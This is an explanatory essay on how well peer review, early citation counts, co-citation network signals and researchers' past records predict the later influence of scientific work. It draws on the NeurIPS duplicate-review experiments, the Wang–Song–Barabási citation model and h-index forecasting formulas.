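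The result that attracted attention was that the three journals had rejected all 14 of the most-cited articles in the sample, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers. But the journals had accepted only about 8% of the manuscripts that were eventually published. If they had picked at random, they would have accepted about one of the 14, and roughly a third of the time they would have missed them all. Even journals that were twice as likely to accept a future hit as an ordinary manuscript would have missed all 14 about one time in ten. More than three quarters of all rejections were made without review, so we would expect about 11 of the 14 to be rejected that way. The result is good evidence that these journals had no strong ability to spot the most influential papers, but not that they were hostile to them.

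Theodora Bloom, the BMJ's executive editor, replied to the study in *Peer review and gatekeeping* (2014). She pointed out that the BMJ's editors look for papers that could change clinical practice and interest many readers, not papers that will collect citations. She also objected to blaming peer review for decisions that editors make alone. Editors do make most decisions at some journals. The University of Vermont described an analysis of more than 110,000 submissions in which editors at *Science* rejected about 80% before any reviewer saw them.

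Editors predict citations poorly even when asked to forecast them. In a study presented at the Peer Review Congress, ten editors sorted BMJ manuscripts into categories by how many citations they expected each to receive. Manuscripts in higher categories tended to receive more citations, but nine of the ten editors put no more than half of the manuscripts in the right category. Agreement between forecast and outcome ranged from 0.02 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

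### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014, programme chairs Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence sent a random tenth of submissions to two independent committees. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, without telling the reviewers. The 2014 counts come from *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021), and the 2021 counts come from *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

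| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of one committee's acceptances that the other rejected | 49% | 51% |

If the 2021 committees had accepted the same number of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35.1% of the papers they both reviewed. They disagreed less than that, mostly because they agreed on what to reject. Another set of reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The 580 papers that neither committee accepted include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. Excluding those raises the disagreement rate to 26.6%.

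The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021 one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or a "spotlight" and the other picked 25, with only three in common. Random picks would have overlapped on about one. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate that disagreement over all acceptances was 35% below the chance level, but only 8% below it for these top picks. They conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. Committees also consider how broad an audience a paper will interest when they choose talks, so the top picks may overstate how arbitrary a more selective conference would be.

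The organisers asked the chairs who had handled the disputed papers to look at the other committee's reviews. In 48% of responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In another 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and the chair thought the other committee was right in only 7%. Sometimes one committee had found a faulty proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed.

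NeurIPS submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments without any clear change in consistency. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) estimated the same disagreement rate for ICLR, another machine-learning conference, by simulating second committees from the spread of public scores on each of 36,113 papers. The estimates ranged from 20% to 25% between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because with four reviewers per paper the method gives 21.9% for 2021, whereas the NeurIPS experiment found 26.6%.

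In a rough comparison across different fields and scales, reviewers of finished papers seem to agree with each other hardly more than reviewers of grant applications do. The two committees' average scores in 2021 correlated at 0.575 before discussion, and Huang found that papers usually had four reviewers that year. If the reviewers' errors were independent, two averages of four scores would correlate at 4r/(1 + 3r), where r is the correlation between two single reviewers. Setting this equal to 0.575 gives r = 0.25. Yusuf found 0.24 for reviewers of British grant applications.

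### NeurIPS scores and later citations

Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence found citation counts for the 414 accepted papers from 2014 and for 680 of the 1,264 rejected ones. The correlation between reviewers' quality scores and the logarithm of citations was 0.05 among accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among rejected papers. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the conference's reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

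Range restriction explains part of this contrast, since the accepted papers are roughly the top quarter by score. If scores follow a bell curve and are equally informative throughout, a correlation of 0.22 among the bottom three quarters implies about 0.3 among all submissions and 0.15 among the top quarter. The observed 0.05 is a little under two standard errors below that 0.15, so the remaining gap could be chance. The 0.22 is also uncertain, because nearly half of the rejected submissions were never found. If most of those were weak papers that nobody cited, the true correlation among rejected papers is higher.

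Even so, there is no sign that seeing the finished work helps reviewers rank the papers they accept. Li and Agha's data on funded NIH grants show a correlation of 0.094 between scores and citations, and the scores were most informative among the best applications. The figures for grants and papers aren't strictly comparable, because one uses raw citation counts and the other uses logarithms.

Two other ratings that reviewers gave in 2014 predicted the accepted papers' citations better than the quality score did. Their yes-or-no judgement of whether a paper might have a major impact correlated with citations at 0.16, and their confidence in their own reviews correlated at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers then find easier to use. Another possibility is that reviewers feel more confident about familiar,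 popular topics, where more people can cite the work. If so, confidence predicts citations partly because it is higher for conventional papers.

Cortes and Lawrence also warn against treating consistency as the goal. Committees that chose papers by the length of their reference lists would agree perfectly but choose badly. An author whose good paper is rejected because judgements are noisy can submit it again and may have better luck, but resubmitting doesn't help if reviewers everywhere undervalue that kind of work. Critics of peer review have long suspected that reviewers undervalue novel work.

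### An experiment with novel proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested this in a real competition at a US medical school. The school invited short proposals for research on endocrine-related disease and received 150. It offered $2,500 for each of the 12 best, and $1 million in seed grants in a later round. Boudreau and colleagues recruited 142 accomplished medical researchers and gave each 15 proposals at random, which produced 2,130 scores. The evaluators worked alone, did not know who had written the proposals, and rated each one's likely impact from 1 to 10.

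The study measured closeness and novelty using the standard keywords that librarians assign to medical papers. An evaluator counted as close to a proposal if its keywords matched those of the evaluator's own publications. A proposal counted as novel if many pairs of its keywords had never appeared together in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers.

Evaluators whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than the most distant evaluators did, compared with a standard deviation of 2.6 across all scores. Evaluators were assigned to proposals at random, so this effect is causal. (Wang cites the experiment for the opposite finding, that evaluators mark down work far from their own.) Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more flaws. Rivalry is a less likely explanation, since they found no extra harshness towards proposals that were both close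 to the evaluator's work and highly novel.

Novel proposals also scored lower, with an estimated drop of 2.67 points from the least to the most novel. Most of the drop came from the most novel fifth, and at low levels of novelty, a little more novelty raised the score. This result is much less secure than the one about closeness, because novelty can't be assigned at random and the estimate depends on statistical controls for topic, length, the applicant's record and other factors. These controls were available only for the 72 proposals from applicants at the host university. The analysis used 689 scores, but every score for a given proposal has the same novelty value, so the effective sample is closer to 72, which is small for so many controls.

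### Bias or sound judgement

Boudreau and colleagues favour the view that reviewers misjudge novel ideas. They argue that experts' knowledge works well inside an established field but becomes unreliable when applied to something new, so experts mistake unfamiliarity for weakness. If they are right, funders reject good ideas, and adding more reviewers will not help because they all make the same mistake.

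Reviewers may instead be right to score novel proposals lower. Most new combinations of ideas may be new because they are unpromising, and reviewers should give lower scores to proposals they expect to fail more often. Boudreau and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out, because they did not observe how the projects turned out. They argue against it on the grounds that if novel proposals were riskier, with some excellent and many poor, their scores would have been more spread out, and they were not. But reviewers can recognise ten long shots without knowing which one will succeed, and it would then be sensible to give all ten similar, low scores.

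Journals show no such penalty. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) studied submissions to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences and measured novelty by unusual combinations of journals in the reference list. More novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted, even when reviewers were equally enthusiastic about less novel ones. An earlier version (2021) found that reviewers at the top journal in the sample were neutral towards novelty and that its editors strongly favoured it. This is the best evidence against a general prejudice. It does not contradict Boudreau and colleagues, since a novel project that has become a manuscript has usually produced some result. If reviewers mark novelty down only while the outcome is unknown, they may be responding to risk rather than unfamiliarity. However, Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty differently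 from the journal study, in which editors strongly influenced the decisions.

How authors present novelty may also affect reviewers' verdicts. *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) analysed 15,328 papers in *Nature Communications* and their reviews. For highly innovative papers, more promotional language was associated with more positive reviews. For moderately innovative ones, it was associated with more disagreement among reviewers about the work's novelty. The journal had accepted all of these papers, so the study could not test whether novelty or promotional language affects the odds of rejection.

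Whether novel work really does worse depends on the measure. Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan found, in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, that the citations of novel papers vary more and often arrive late. Novel papers also tend to appear in journals with a lower impact factor (a journal's average citations per recent article), and Social Science Space puts the gap at 18% for highly novel papers. Moderately novel papers were more likely than usual to become top-cited, but only when the researchers counted citations over at least nine years. We would expect this pattern of lower-impact journals and more eventual hits if novel work were undervalued. But the earlier version of Teplitskiy and colleagues' study found no strong link between a submission's novelty and either the average or the spread of its citations. *Triadic Novelty* (2025) found that papers introducing new topics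 received neither significantly more nor significantly fewer citations over five years, while papers with two other kinds of novelty received more. All of these studies leave out projects that failed before producing a paper, so they probably make novelty look less risky for funders than it is.

Novel projects can also have more impact on average even if most of them fail. Suppose that 100 conventional projects receive 60 citations each, while of 100 novel projects, 90 receive 10 citations each and the other 10 receive 700 each. The novel projects average 79 citations, so they are the better group to fund if the aim is to maximise citations. A reviewer who scored each proposal by its most likely result would be right about 90 of the novel projects but would still favour the conventional group. Taking logarithms of the citation counts, as Cortes and Lawrence did, can hide the novel group's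 advantage, because the conventional projects then have the higher average.

### Data that would separate the two explanations

A direct test would compare proposals that received the same score. With scores coded so that higher is better, a researcher would estimate

later impact = a + b × review score + c × novelty

If c is positive, novel projects do better than others with the same score, and reviewers undervalue them. If c is zero, the discount is about right. A negative c would suggest that reviewers overvalue novelty, but noise in the scores can also produce one. If novel proposals are weaker on average, their high scores will owe more to luck than other proposals' high scores do, even when no reviewer is biased. The test therefore requires scores averaged over many reviewers, as in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment, where about 14 reviewers scored each proposal.

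It also needs outcomes for proposals that reviewers disliked. A funder would have to fund some proposals at random, a test that Lindner and Nakamura say nobody has run, and record their novelty in advance. Researchers would then have to wait about a decade, because some work is recognized late, as the next section describes. They would include projects that produced nothing, and report average citations and the share of very highly cited projects as well as the typical result.

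No study so far meets these conditions, but Wang used ICLR's rejected papers to test the idea behind "golden tickets", which let one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would turn down. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has used them since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. The premise is that one enthusiastic reviewer can see merit that an average score hides. Wang ranked the rejected papers by the gap between their highest and second-highest scores, after adjusting for the panel's average, and simulated accepting enough top-ranked papers to enlarge each year's conference by 10%. In later citations, these papers did about as well as papers drawn at random, while those with the highest average scores did better by 7.75 percentile points.

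This is evidence against the idea that panels routinely reject future hits that one member has recognised. It is weaker evidence about novelty, because a lone enthusiast may like a paper for reasons other than its novelty, and a novel idea that every reviewer misunderstands will have no enthusiast. Consistent with this, reviewers in Teplitskiy and colleagues' data disagreed no more about novel manuscripts than about others, as Wadley reports for the University of Michigan.

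There is less evidence from actual funding. Wang cites a study of ARPA-E, a US energy research agency whose programme directors choose projects themselves. The directors favoured proposals that reviewers disagreed about and proposals that reviewers called creative. These projects did not perform significantly worse in the short term, but that does not show that the choices were good ones. The Health Research Council of New Zealand is better placed to run the full test, since it already allocates one of its grant schemes by ballot among applications that pass peer review. Comparing the novel and conventional winners of that ballot would show whether novel projects do worse once reviewers have judged them acceptable, but not what happens to the ideas that reviewers reject before the ballot.

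## Early citations as a predictor of a paper's later influence

Reviewers judge a paper before most other scientists have seen it. A few years after publication, the citation count shows how some of those scientists reacted, and for most papers early and later counts go together. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, showed why the raw early count is still a poor forecast. Papers with equal counts after five years end up with very different totals. Early counts are also least informative about the biggest successes: physics papers that had at least 400 citations after 30 years had fewer at age two than their later success would suggest. (Dashun Wang, the first author, is not the Jian Wang who studied novelty with Veugelers and Stephan.)

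### The Wang–Song–Barabási model

The model combines three influences on how fast a paper gathers citations: cumulative advantage, ageing and fitness. Cumulative advantage, also called preferential attachment, means that papers with many citations attract more, because researchers find papers through other papers' reference lists. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price used this idea decades ago to explain why a few papers collect so many citations. Ageing counteracts this advantage as later work absorbs a paper's ideas and its novelty fades. Fitness covers the remaining differences between papers. Wang and colleagues treat it as the research community's response to a paper and do not try to measure the paper's intrinsic value.

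Written as a yearly rate, the model is

new citations per year = λ × (c + m) × P(t)

Here c is the number of citations so far, λ is fitness, and P(t) is a bell curve in the logarithm of the paper's age t, which rises after publication and then slowly declines. The constant m gives a paper with no citations a chance of getting its first. Solving the equation gives the cumulative number of citations at age t:

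c(t) = m × (exp(λ × Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which climbs from 0 to 1 as the paper ages.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Relative fitness | Strength of the response to this paper compared with other papers |
| μ | Immediacy | Logarithm of the age at which Φ reaches one half; a larger μ means later citations |
| σ | Longevity | Spread of the citations over time; a larger σ means a slower decline |
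| m | (constant) | Average number of references in a new paper, set to 30 for every paper |

For a very old paper, Φ is close to 1, so the lifetime citation total is m × (exp(λ) − 1), which depends only on the paper's fitness, λ. A λ of 1 gives 52 citations, 2 gives 192 and 3 gives 573. The parameters μ and σ affect only when the citations arrive.

### Extrapolating from five years

Suppose a paper has 11, 33, 58, 85 and 113 citations at the end of each of its first five years. The curve with λ = 2.87, μ = 1.48 and σ = 1.2 passes through all five numbers. (Wang and colleagues fitted these values to a real physics paper, assuming that their μ of 7.38 refers to days; the value of 1.48 is for years.) To forecast the total at age 30, a researcher puts t = 30 into the formula:

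- (ln 30 − 1.48)/1.2 = 1.60
- Φ(1.60) = 0.945
- 2.87 × 0.945 = 2.713
- 30 × (exp(2.713) − 1) = 422 citations

The same steps give 231 citations at age ten, and the lifetime total is 30 × (exp(2.87) − 1) = 499.

The example also shows how much cumulative advantage can amplify luck. If a newspaper story brought this paper ten extra citations by the end of its second year and λ, μ and σ stayed the same, the paper would end up with about 85 more citations than it would have had without the story, because in the model each early citation attracts others.

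### How well the model fits and forecasts

Wang and colleagues first checked whether the formula could fit citation histories that were already complete. They used 7,775 papers that the *Physical Review* journals published between 1950 and 1980, each of which received more than 30 citations in 30 years. After they rescaled each paper's history by its own λ, μ and σ, the histories fell onto a single curve. So did the histories of papers that 12 prominent journals published in 1990.

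Because the model has three adjustable parameters per paper, a good fit is only weak evidence that it has the causes right. *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited* (2021) compares it with a model borrowed from epidemics and finds that both can reproduce many different citation patterns by adjusting a few parameters. Guo and Suo (2014), in *Comment on "Quantifying Long-term Scientific Impact"*, argue that the derivation of the formula contains a mathematical error. Neither point matters much for forecasting alone, since a formula with a doubtful derivation can still extrapolate well.

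Wang and colleagues tested the formula's forecasts on 4,492 *Physical Review* papers from the 1960s. They fitted the formula to each paper's early citation history and compared its forecast with the actual citation count 30 years after publication. For 93.5% of the papers, the actual count fell within two standard deviations of the forecast. The article's main text gives this figure for five years of early data, but a caption gives it for ten. Three older growth formulas, the logistic, Bass and Gompertz curves, did much worse, each underestimating the count by more than two standard deviations for more than half of the papers.

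The 93.5% figure shows good calibration, but a forecaster who gave very wide ranges could match it. If errors follow a bell curve, about 95% of outcomes should fall within two standard deviations, however wide that range is. The test also covered only papers with at least ten citations in their first five years, so it excluded those that started slowly.

The article makes a stronger case against very short citation windows. Papers from *Cell*, *PNAS* and *Physical Review B* with a λ of about 1 had different citation counts in their first few years, but similar counts by year 20. In contrast, the counts of papers with five to nine citations at age two later diverged. Some of the convergence is probably automatic, because papers with similar λ would have similar final counts if Wang and colleagues estimated λ from the full citation histories, but this doesn't explain the divergence.

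Short windows can mislead about whole journals too. The impact factor of *Cell* fell from 38.7 in 1998 to around 30 a decade later, while that of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 28.7 to 50. Yet the model's estimate of lifetime citations for a *Cell* paper rose from 366 to 573 between 1996 and 2005. The impact factor did not reflect this rise because it counts only citations to recent papers, and the typical time *Cell* papers took to attract citations had grown from 2.4 to 4 years.

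### The dispute over short histories

In a 2014 critique in *Science*, Jian Wang, Yajun Mei and Diana Hicks repeated the analysis of Dashun Wang and his colleagues' model and found that it gave some papers implausibly large parameters, which led to enormous forecast errors. They reported that it predicted long-term citations less accurately than simply using a paper's short-term citations as the estimate. Dashun Wang and his colleagues replied that the errors came from overfitting, where the fitted curve follows chance bumps in the data, and that standard statistical methods can prevent it. They also maintained that their model beat the simple method even without that correction.

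The invented paper above shows how the problem arises. Three quite different curves match its first five years almost equally well.

| Curve | λ | μ | σ | Citations at ages 1 to 5 | Age 10 | Age 30 | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early peak | 2.30 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 10, 33, 60, 87, 112 | 195 | 261 | 269 |
| Original fit | 2.87 | 1.48 | 1.20 | 11, 33, 58, 85, 113 | 231 | 422 | 499 |
| Late peak | 4.00 | 2.02 | 1.47 | 12, 32, 57, 84, 113 | 271 | 788 | 1,608 |

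The curves differ by at most about three citations in the first five years, but their lifetime totals differ by a factor of six. A paper that gets around 25 citations a year will vary by about five from year to year through chance alone, so nobody could tell from these data which curve is right. The forecast depends mostly on whether yearly citations have peaked, and five years is too short here to show that.

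Predicted citations grow exponentially with λ, so a few bad fits can also greatly inflate the average error. A fitted λ of 10 implies more than 660,000 citations, and one such paper among thousands would dominate the mean. This may explain why the two sides reached opposite conclusions about the same model, since a method can be more accurate for most papers and still have a far higher average error.

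The usual remedy for overfitting is regularisation, which pulls each paper's parameters towards values typical of other papers unless the data strongly support different ones. This would rule out the absurd forecasts, but it would also lower the forecast for a paper that really does have a λ of 4, until enough years had passed to show it. The model would then be less useful to a funder hoping to spot the rare paper that outweighs all the others. *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited* later found that the model predicted long-term citations remarkably well for two of the classes into which it sorts papers. The critique therefore showed that a forecast from five years of data needs a wide margin of error and that any such model should have to beat the plain early count, but not that the model is useless.

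### Papers that sleep for decades

The model cannot predict events outside a paper's own history. Wang and colleagues give the example of superconductivity papers that gained new citations after physicists discovered high-temperature superconductors in the 1980s. Another example is the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi's work on random networks, whose citations rose sharply four decades after publication, when network science became a field.

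Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured how common such delays are in 22 million papers from the natural and social sciences. Earlier researchers had chosen a cut-off for how long a paper must sleep and how many citations it must then receive, so the number they found depended on the cut-off. Ke and colleagues replaced it with a "beauty coefficient". They draw a straight line from the paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and add up how far the real counts fall below the line:

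B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

In this formula, cₜ is the number of citations in year t, ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year, and the sum runs from publication to the best year. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores 0. A paper with no citations until it gets 20 in year 10 scores 90, and one with none until it gets 20 in year 20 scores 190. A physics paper from 1951 that had few citations a year until 1994 scored 1,722.

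The scores are continuous, with no natural cutoff between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Chance does not explain the high scores. When Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, keeping their order in time, the highest score was only about 30. Many of the top papers became influential more than 50 years after publication. The statistician Karl Pearson's 1901 paper drew little attention for over a century, and the physics list includes the famous 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, so a famous author does not guarantee early attention. The interest often came from another discipline, so a funder watching only the paper's own field would have missed it.

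Ke and colleagues say that existing citation models cannot predict these late rises, because in every such model a paper either starts to collect citations early or never collects many. They left open how far the Wang–Song–Barabási model is compatible with their data. That model can describe a late rise after it has happened, by assigning a large μ, but it has no data to fit when a paper is still uncited at age five.

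But most neglected papers stay neglected. The great majority in Ke and colleagues' data had low scores, and van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, reports from his earlier work that the probability of waking from a deep sleep falls steeply as the sleep gets longer. A lack of citations is therefore a poor reason to expect later influence. Still, forecasters who rely on early counts will miss the few exceptions, which include some of the most important papers of the century.

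### Novel papers start slowly

Novel papers tend to gain their citations late, as the previous section noted, so forecasts from early citations will tend to underestimate their later influence. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found this delay in a study of 1,056,936 articles published in 2001 across all disciplines. They called an article novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of journals that were far apart.

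Wang and Veugelers found that novel papers were less likely than others to be among the top-cited over a short window, so ranking the 2001 papers after three years would have underrated the group more likely to be top-cited in the long run. A forecaster could correct for this by measuring novelty and giving novel papers a larger μ. This would improve predictions of the group's average but wouldn't help pick out individual papers, because novel papers' citations vary so widely.

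This matters for the earlier question of whether reviewers undervalue novel proposals, because a study that judged reviewers' scepticism by two or three years of citations would tend to support it even if the reviewers were wrong.

### Breakthrough signals in co-citation networks

A group that began at NIH has tried to forecast the success of whole topics instead of single papers. Davis, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of transformative breakthroughs in biomedical research*, use co-citation, which links two papers when later papers cite both. Papers on the same subject have many such links and form a cluster, even if they appeared in unrelated journals. The method has four steps:

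1. Build a co-citation network for each year, using only papers published by then, and divide it into topics. The whole of PubMed yields about 50,000.
2. Connect each year's topics to the next year's, to follow how they grow, split and merge.
3. Compare topics that led to known breakthroughs with other topics, and find what distinguished them beforehand.
4. Search other years for topics with the same features.

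For the third step, the group chose 21 breakthroughs, defined as topics recognised with a major award such as a Nobel Prize or a Lasker Award. Townson (2026), in *Mirror mirror on the wall, what is the fairest funding call?*, an outside summary of the work, reports that the best indicator was the percentage of a topic's papers that were new since the previous year. The presence of unusually influential papers and close links between papers also helped. Journal prestige would not have replaced these indicators, since 135 of the comparison topics appeared, on average, in more highly cited journals than the breakthrough topics.

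The group then searched two periods, 1994–1997 and 2014–2017. Kristine Willis, one of the authors, reports the earlier results in *Making Our Own Luck*. The method flagged 18 topics, and the group traced 17 of them to a breakthrough. The one clear false alarm was COX-2 inhibitors, a class of painkillers that doctors celebrated until researchers linked one of them, Vioxx, to serious heart problems and its maker withdrew it.

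Seventeen breakthroughs from 18 flagged topics is remarkable when the method flags only four or five topics in 50,000 each year. But with so few cases, the margin of error runs from roughly 74% to 99%, and the count depends on a looser definition of success than the one used to build the method. Townson reports that two of the 18 topics had no major award, so only 16 count by the prize standard. Willis counts the development of questionnaires on the quality of life of people with HIV as a breakthrough, while acknowledging that she and her colleagues found no significant recognition for the people behind it. The questionnaires may well be a breakthrough, but the researchers knew which topics their method had flagged when they looked for breakthroughs in them. A fairer test would mix the 18 with other fast-growing topics from the same years and have judges look for breakthroughs without knowing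 which topics had been flagged.

The number of breakthroughs the method missed matters just as much, because without that count a funder cannot tell whether the 17 were most of the period's breakthroughs or a small share. Willis accepts that the method may not catch every breakthrough, and says that the small number of cases makes it difficult to formally estimate accuracy.

The reported lead times also need careful interpretation. Davis and colleagues report signals up to 12 years before the breakthrough, and Willis gives an average of five years before the discovery and up to 30 before a major prize. But in Willis's main example, the hormone leptin, the signal appeared in the data for 1996, after Jeffrey Friedman's team had identified the gene in 1994 and three papers had shown in 1995 that its product regulates body weight. The signal came 14 years before the Lasker Award but a year or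 two after the discovery. Another of the 17 hits was the sequencing of the human genome, which was already a large and famous government project in the mid-1990s. For topics like these, the method is useful for picking out the most important of the subjects that specialists already find exciting.

Less is known about topics from 2014–2017, because many have not had time to succeed or fail. In replies to readers of the Good Science Project newsletter, Willis points to optical coherence tomography angiography, a way of imaging blood vessels in the eye. The method flagged it in data from 2016. Three of the technique's developers won a Lasker Award in 2023, but the award was for the older imaging method on which the angiography builds, so it is only partial confirmation.

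A related preprint, *Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research*, trained a model on similar features to identify topics that would later yield drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, an outcome that does not depend on prizes or the researchers' own judgement. The model flagged 80% of the drugs in advance, and 65% at least eight years before approval, in most cases before mid-stage clinical trials had begun. Its F1 score, which combines the share of drugs found with the share of flags that were correct, was 0.84 out of 1. If the F1 score uses 80% as the share found, about 88% of the flags were correct. That percentage would be lower if drug-producing topics were rarer in practice than in the test.

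### Attention and merit

All of these forecasts start from published work that other scientists have begun to cite. NIH's *Case Study Diving Into Predicted Breakthrough Publications* describes its predicted breakthroughs as areas that are "gaining traction through citations". Willis similarly writes that scientists "vote with their feet" by moving into a topic. The method detects that movement early, and scientists have good reasons for much of it, since their careers depend on the problems they choose. But they also follow money and fashion, and the COX-2 inhibitors attracted the same rush of interest as the successes.

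One reader of the Good Science Project newsletter objected that the signal favours well-funded fields, because only they have enough researchers to produce a burst of papers. If funders acted on the signal, it could also become self-fulfilling, because the extra money could produce the predicted papers and citations. Willis says that a few researchers would find it hard to create a signal by citing one another, but this difficulty would not stop a funder from creating one by accident.

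She proposes an experiment that could separate the accuracy of the forecast from the effect of the money. An agency would take the roughly 30 topics flagged between 2018 and 2023, choose half at random, and support them for a decade at about $300 million a year. Comparing the halves would show what the extra money achieved, and the unsupported half would show how often flagged topics succeed without it. Adding some unflagged topics would show whether flagged topics succeed more often than others.

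Even a successful experiment would help only with choices between topics that already have a literature. A grant proposal for an untried idea has no citations to extrapolate and no place in a co-citation network. If its first paper appears three years after the award, the funder will not have five years of citations until eight years after the decision. Models that forecast citations from a paper's text avoid the five-year wait for citations, but they still require the paper. When the funder decides, the only citation data available are for the applicant's earlier work.

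## Researchers' past records as a predictor of future work

Committees rely on applicants' publication records when they hire people and award grants, and Li and Agha's controls showed that reviewers' scores partly reflect those records. How well a record predicts future work depends on whether the committee wants to forecast a cumulative total, a decade of work or the next paper.

### Forecasting the h-index

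The h-index combines output and citations in one number. It is the largest number h for which a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. Someone whose papers have 30, 12, 5, 4 and 2 citations has an h-index of 4.

Acuna, Allesina and Kording (2012), in *Future impact*, presented formulas that predict a scientist's h-index up to ten years ahead. They used 3,293 scientists, nearly all of them neuroscientists. Ball, in *Can scientists’ success be reduced to a formula, asks Philip Ball*, gives the version for one year ahead:

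h next year = 0.76 + 0.37√n + 0.97h − 0.07y + 0.02j + 0.03q

Here h is the current h-index, n the number of papers, y the number of years since the first one, j the number of different journals and q the number of papers in leading journals. (Ball prints the exponent of n as −1/2, but the model uses the square root.) For example, a scientist might have an h-index of 10 eight years after the first paper, with 25 papers in 12 journals, two of those papers in leading journals. The model predicts an h-index of 12.05 for the next year, and the current h-index contributes 9.7 of that.

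Singer's *Crystal ball* (2012) reports that the formula explained 67% of the variance in forecasts five years ahead, compared with about 50% for the current h-index alone. Northwestern University's *Predicting the Future Success of Scientists* (2012) called the formula "more than twice as accurate" as the h-index, a larger improvement than the five-year figures show, and suggested using it in hiring, tenure and funding decisions.

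### A total that can only grow

Penner, Pan and colleagues (2013), in *On the Predictability of Future Impact in Science*, tested the approach on 762 physicists, biologists and mathematicians and found a flaw in the target. An h-index never falls, so the future value always contains the present one. Suppose that everyone's h-index grows by a random amount each year, with the same average for all. Nobody's future gains are then predictable, yet the h-index after t years still correlates with the h-index Δt years later:

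r = √(t/(t + Δt))

Ten years into a career, a five-year forecast would explain 10/15 = 67% of the variance. The neuroscientists in Acuna and colleagues' sample had published their first papers 5 to 12 years earlier, and the formula gives 50% to 71% over that range. In Nature's *Divinations of academic success may be flawed* (2013), Raj Kumar Pan, one of the critics, compared the problem to predicting someone's height from their height a year earlier. The correlation would be high even if the forecaster knew nothing about growth.

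However, for prominent biologists five years into their careers, Penner and colleagues could explain 73% of the variance in the h-index ten years later, while the random formula explains only 33%. Some of this extra accuracy comes from papers the scientists had already written. In *Predicting Scholars' Scientific Impact*, Mazloumian (2012) found that the future citations of existing papers are easy to predict, while those of papers not yet written are "hardly predictable". The unwritten papers are the ones a university pays for when it hires someone, or a funder when it backs a new project.

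When Penner and colleagues predicted the gain in h-index instead of the total, accuracy dropped sharply and was lowest for young researchers. They also compared successive five-year periods, counting only papers and citations from within each period, and found low but significant correlations. They regard their results for prominent scientists as an upper limit for everyone else. That is doubtful, because range restriction may have weakened the correlations in such a select group.

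Mixing career stages also makes the formula look more accurate than it is, since older scientists have higher totals both now and later. Penner, Petersen and colleagues (2013), in *The case for caution in predicting scientists’ future impact*, applied it to 100 assistant professors of physics. It predicted fairly well with all career ages combined, but poorly for people one to three years past their first paper, about whom a committee has the least other evidence.

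Acuna replied in Nature that the formula still beats the h-index alone, which committees were already using. But the psychologist Miguel García-Pérez found that he could match the formula by assuming that researchers would keep publishing and collecting citations at their recent rate. The h-index has also become a worse predictor of scientific awards. Its rank correlation with awards five years later fell from 0.32 in 2004 to 0.24 in 2014, according to *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*. A version that divides credit among co-authors held up better, with a correlation of 0.33 in 2014.

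### A stable personal factor and luck

A scientist's record might predict the general level of their future work but not when their best work will come. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, studied 2,887 physicists who had each published for at least 20 years. The team included all three developers of the Wang–Song–Barabási model. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire.

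Most of the physicists published their biggest hit within 20 years of starting. When the team shuffled each physicist's citation counts among that person's own papers, the ages at which hits occurred hardly changed. The early peak therefore comes from how many papers scientists write at each age, not from a decline in the quality of their papers.

The order is random, but some physicists' papers consistently get more citations than others'. The team captured this with a simple formula:

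c₁₀ = Q × p

Here c₁₀ is a paper's citation count after ten years. Q is a constant for each scientist, and p is the luck of the particular project, which comes from the same distribution for everyone. In the fitted model the median p is about 2.5, and one paper in a hundred has a p of about 24 or more. Three physicists in the study, each with about 100 papers, had Q values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49. The model implies these citation counts for them:

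| | Q = 9.99 | Q = 3.31 | Q = 1.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper with median luck | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Paper with one-in-a-hundred luck | 237 | 78 | 35 |

The third physicist's luckiest paper beats a typical paper by the first, but comes nowhere near the first physicist's luckiest.

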